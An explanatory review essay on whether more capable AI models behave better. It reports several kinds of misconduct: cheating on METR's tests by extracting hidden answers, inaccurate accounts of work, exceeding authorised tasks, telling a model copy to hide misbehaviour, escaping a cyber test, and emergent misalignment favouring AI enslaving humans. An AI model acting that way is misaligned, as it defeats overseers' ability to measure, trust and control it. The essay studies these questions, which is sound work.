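Researchers can compare the same model in different languages, much as studies of people compare brothers. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, higher scores on knowledge questions went with fewer successful attacks on the model's safeguards, at a correlation of −0.47. After subtracting the average for each model and each language, the correlation was −0.03, so a model that was unusually knowledgeable in a particular language was no safer in that language. Most of the original correlation therefore seems to come from other differences between the models or the languages.

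Models from the same company allow another rough comparison. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on avoiding harm.

### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change a model's conduct a great deal without making it more intelligent, sometimes by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight chosen questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some in favour of AI enslaving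 humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers.

A control experiment is evidence against a loss of ability as the cause. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. That copy gave almost no misaligned answers. If learning to write bad code had damaged the model's reasoning and so caused the misalignment, both copies should have given such answers. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

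Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the damage is broad but uneven. They found that the narrow training shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the training examples and for unrelated questions, which may be how training on code affects answers about other subjects. The original model's internal activity on a question also helped predict how badly the retrained model would answer it, so some of the unevenness seems to come from what the model had learned earlier.

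These results suggest that a model's conduct in one situation is related to its conduct in others, even though scores on different safety tests are only weakly correlated. But in Betley and colleagues' experiment, only about 20% of the model's answers to the chosen questions were misaligned, so it hadn't become consistently malicious.

### Reasoning models and cooperation

Many newer models work through a problem step by step before answering. This helps them with mathematics and planning but may make them less cooperative. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had pairs of models from four companies play games like those in the human experiments. Only one model in each pair reasoned step by step.

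In their public goods game, each of four players can keep some points or give them to the group. The researchers double whatever players give and divide it equally among the four, so a player who gives 100 points gets only 50 back. But if everyone gives 100, each gets 200 back. The table shows how often the models cooperated in 100 trials of two games, and how much they gave away in the dictator game, first without and then with extra reasoning.

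| Models | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 | 41%, 32% |

The reasoning model gave less or cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the drop varied greatly. Claude still cooperated more than 90% of the time with reasoning, so reasoning doesn't necessarily eliminate cooperation. DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning.

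The models in a pair may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also told GPT-4o to break the decision into steps. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. However, GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". The method may therefore have led the model to treat an open question as one about its own gain.

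In ten-round public goods games, groups of four GPT-4o copies earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 copies. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, which fell as the game went on.

This looks like the opposite of the human experiments, in which people with higher Raven scores learned to cooperate in long games. But those people knew how likely another round was, whereas the researchers told the models only that "future interactions are uncertain". The models also had no use for the points. A low contribution may mean that a model treated the exercise as a puzzle about maximising its own score, and the model may behave differently when real people depend on it.

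### Do abler models pursue goals more consistently?

A model with bad aims is more dangerous if it pursues them consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by asking models the same question many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, and one whose errors are all random has an incoherence of 1.

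Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model becomes less erratic overall. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a large one has a total error of 0.20, of which 0.08 is variance. Incoherence rises from 25% to 40%, although the large model has less bias and less variance. Most of the experiments used exam questions and programming problems, and inconsistent mistakes on those are weak evidence about whether a model would stick to an aim such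 as avoiding shutdown.

Studies of preferences measure something closer to goals. Researchers repeatedly ask a model to choose between two options and look for cycles, in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) covered 20 models and found that more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 on one set of choices. Part of this may come from weak models that mostly pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Without the models that had a strong tendency to do this, the correlation was −0.60 on that set and only −0.25 on another, and the weaker correlation could easily be chance.

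*Incoherent Values?* (2026) finds no tendency among 16 models for larger ones to have more coherent values. Some small models did about as well as a much more capable version of GPT-5.4. Size is an imperfect measure of ability, however. Companies often train small models on the output of large ones, and this may pass on consistent preferences along with skills.

A model with consistent preferences may still not behave consistently for long. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reviews evidence that models drift from their usual persona in long conversations, and that they comply more readily with harmful requests the further they drift. More consistency would therefore help if the usual persona is well behaved but make things worse if the model has harmful aims, which is why the independence of intelligence and goals matters here too.

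### When an ability score depends on honesty

Correlating ability with conduct requires measuring the two separately, and cheating can make that impossible. METR (2026), which tests advanced AI models, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

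METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it put code into its interim submissions that revealed the hidden tests. The estimate of its ability then depended on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
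|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the test can measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a reliable measure of the model's ability. If cheating counts as failure, a model that could have solved a task honestly but took a shortcut gets no credit for its ability, so the result also depends on how often the model follows the rules. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated removes most of the evidence about long tasks.

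Cheating usually counts as failure, so a model that cheats more gets a lower ability score. This would create a positive correlation between ability and honesty even if the two were unrelated. Counting cheating as success would push the correlation the other way. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how much models cheat, so the rate isn't a fixed trait of the model.

### Newer models in developers' own tests

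Developers compare each new model with earlier ones, and many of their results are encouraging. In Anthropic's recent Claude Opus models, for example, greater ability brought no obvious general decline in conduct. In November 2025 Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.5 as broadly well aligned, with low rates of undesirable behaviour. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was more capable in many ways, and Anthropic found a similarly low overall rate of misaligned behaviour, though some kinds increased. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported gains over Opus 4.8 in programming, computer use and scientific reasoning, and no new concerning alignment properties.

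Some evidence from outside the companies points the same way. In Wang and colleagues' larger sample, more capable models resisted jailbreaks somewhat better, and the margin of error, from 0.03 to 0.60, just excludes zero. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* also cites research in which larger models were better at judging which questions they could answer. This ability makes honest answers easier to give, because a model can warn its user when it is likely to be wrong.

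Improvements like these may not come from ability itself. Companies have learned more about safety training as their models have become more capable, so the newest models usually have more of both. This makes it hard to tell what ability does by itself, just as schooling does with Nordic conscripts.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them first. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it after the tests.

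Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing. This persistence may partly explain why it overstepped. A model that keeps looking for ways around obstacles will finish more work, but some of those obstacles are limits the user meant it to respect. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the balance as a trade-off. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, so the link between persistence and overstepping remains a plausible guess.

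The good results are also harder to interpret than the bad ones. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported faults in GPT-5.6 Sol, because the same monitoring might catch something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them. OpenAI reported attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR saw the model reasoning about being tested.

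### The tendency to misbehave and the power to do harm

A model can become better behaved and more dangerous at the same time. Roughly,

rate of harm = rate of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose an older model tries something harmful in 2% of tasks and succeeds in 10% of those attempts. It then does harm in 2 of every 1,000 tasks. If a newer model tries half as often but succeeds 60% of the time, it does harm in 6 of every 1,000. Each success may also do more damage, because a more capable model can break into better-defended systems.

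Some safety tests don't separate a model's willingness to do harm from its ability to do it. AgentHarm, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues used, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest of the 18 models, but it was also one of the weakest on science questions. Its AgentHarm score can't show how much of the result was due to unwillingness and how much to inability.

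Anthropic's overall ratings are for alignment risk, not the rate of bad behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a similar rating for Opus 5, "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

A model's rating can get worse even if its intentions and behaviour don't. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes part of its assessment to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The company may have become less sure what its models would do, without evidence that each new model was more inclined to misbehave than the last.

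METR focused on GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities rather than its alignment because it thinks limited ability is currently the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve. A model that tends to exceed its instructions can do little damage if it can't get past a login page, but OpenAI's agents have already escaped a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
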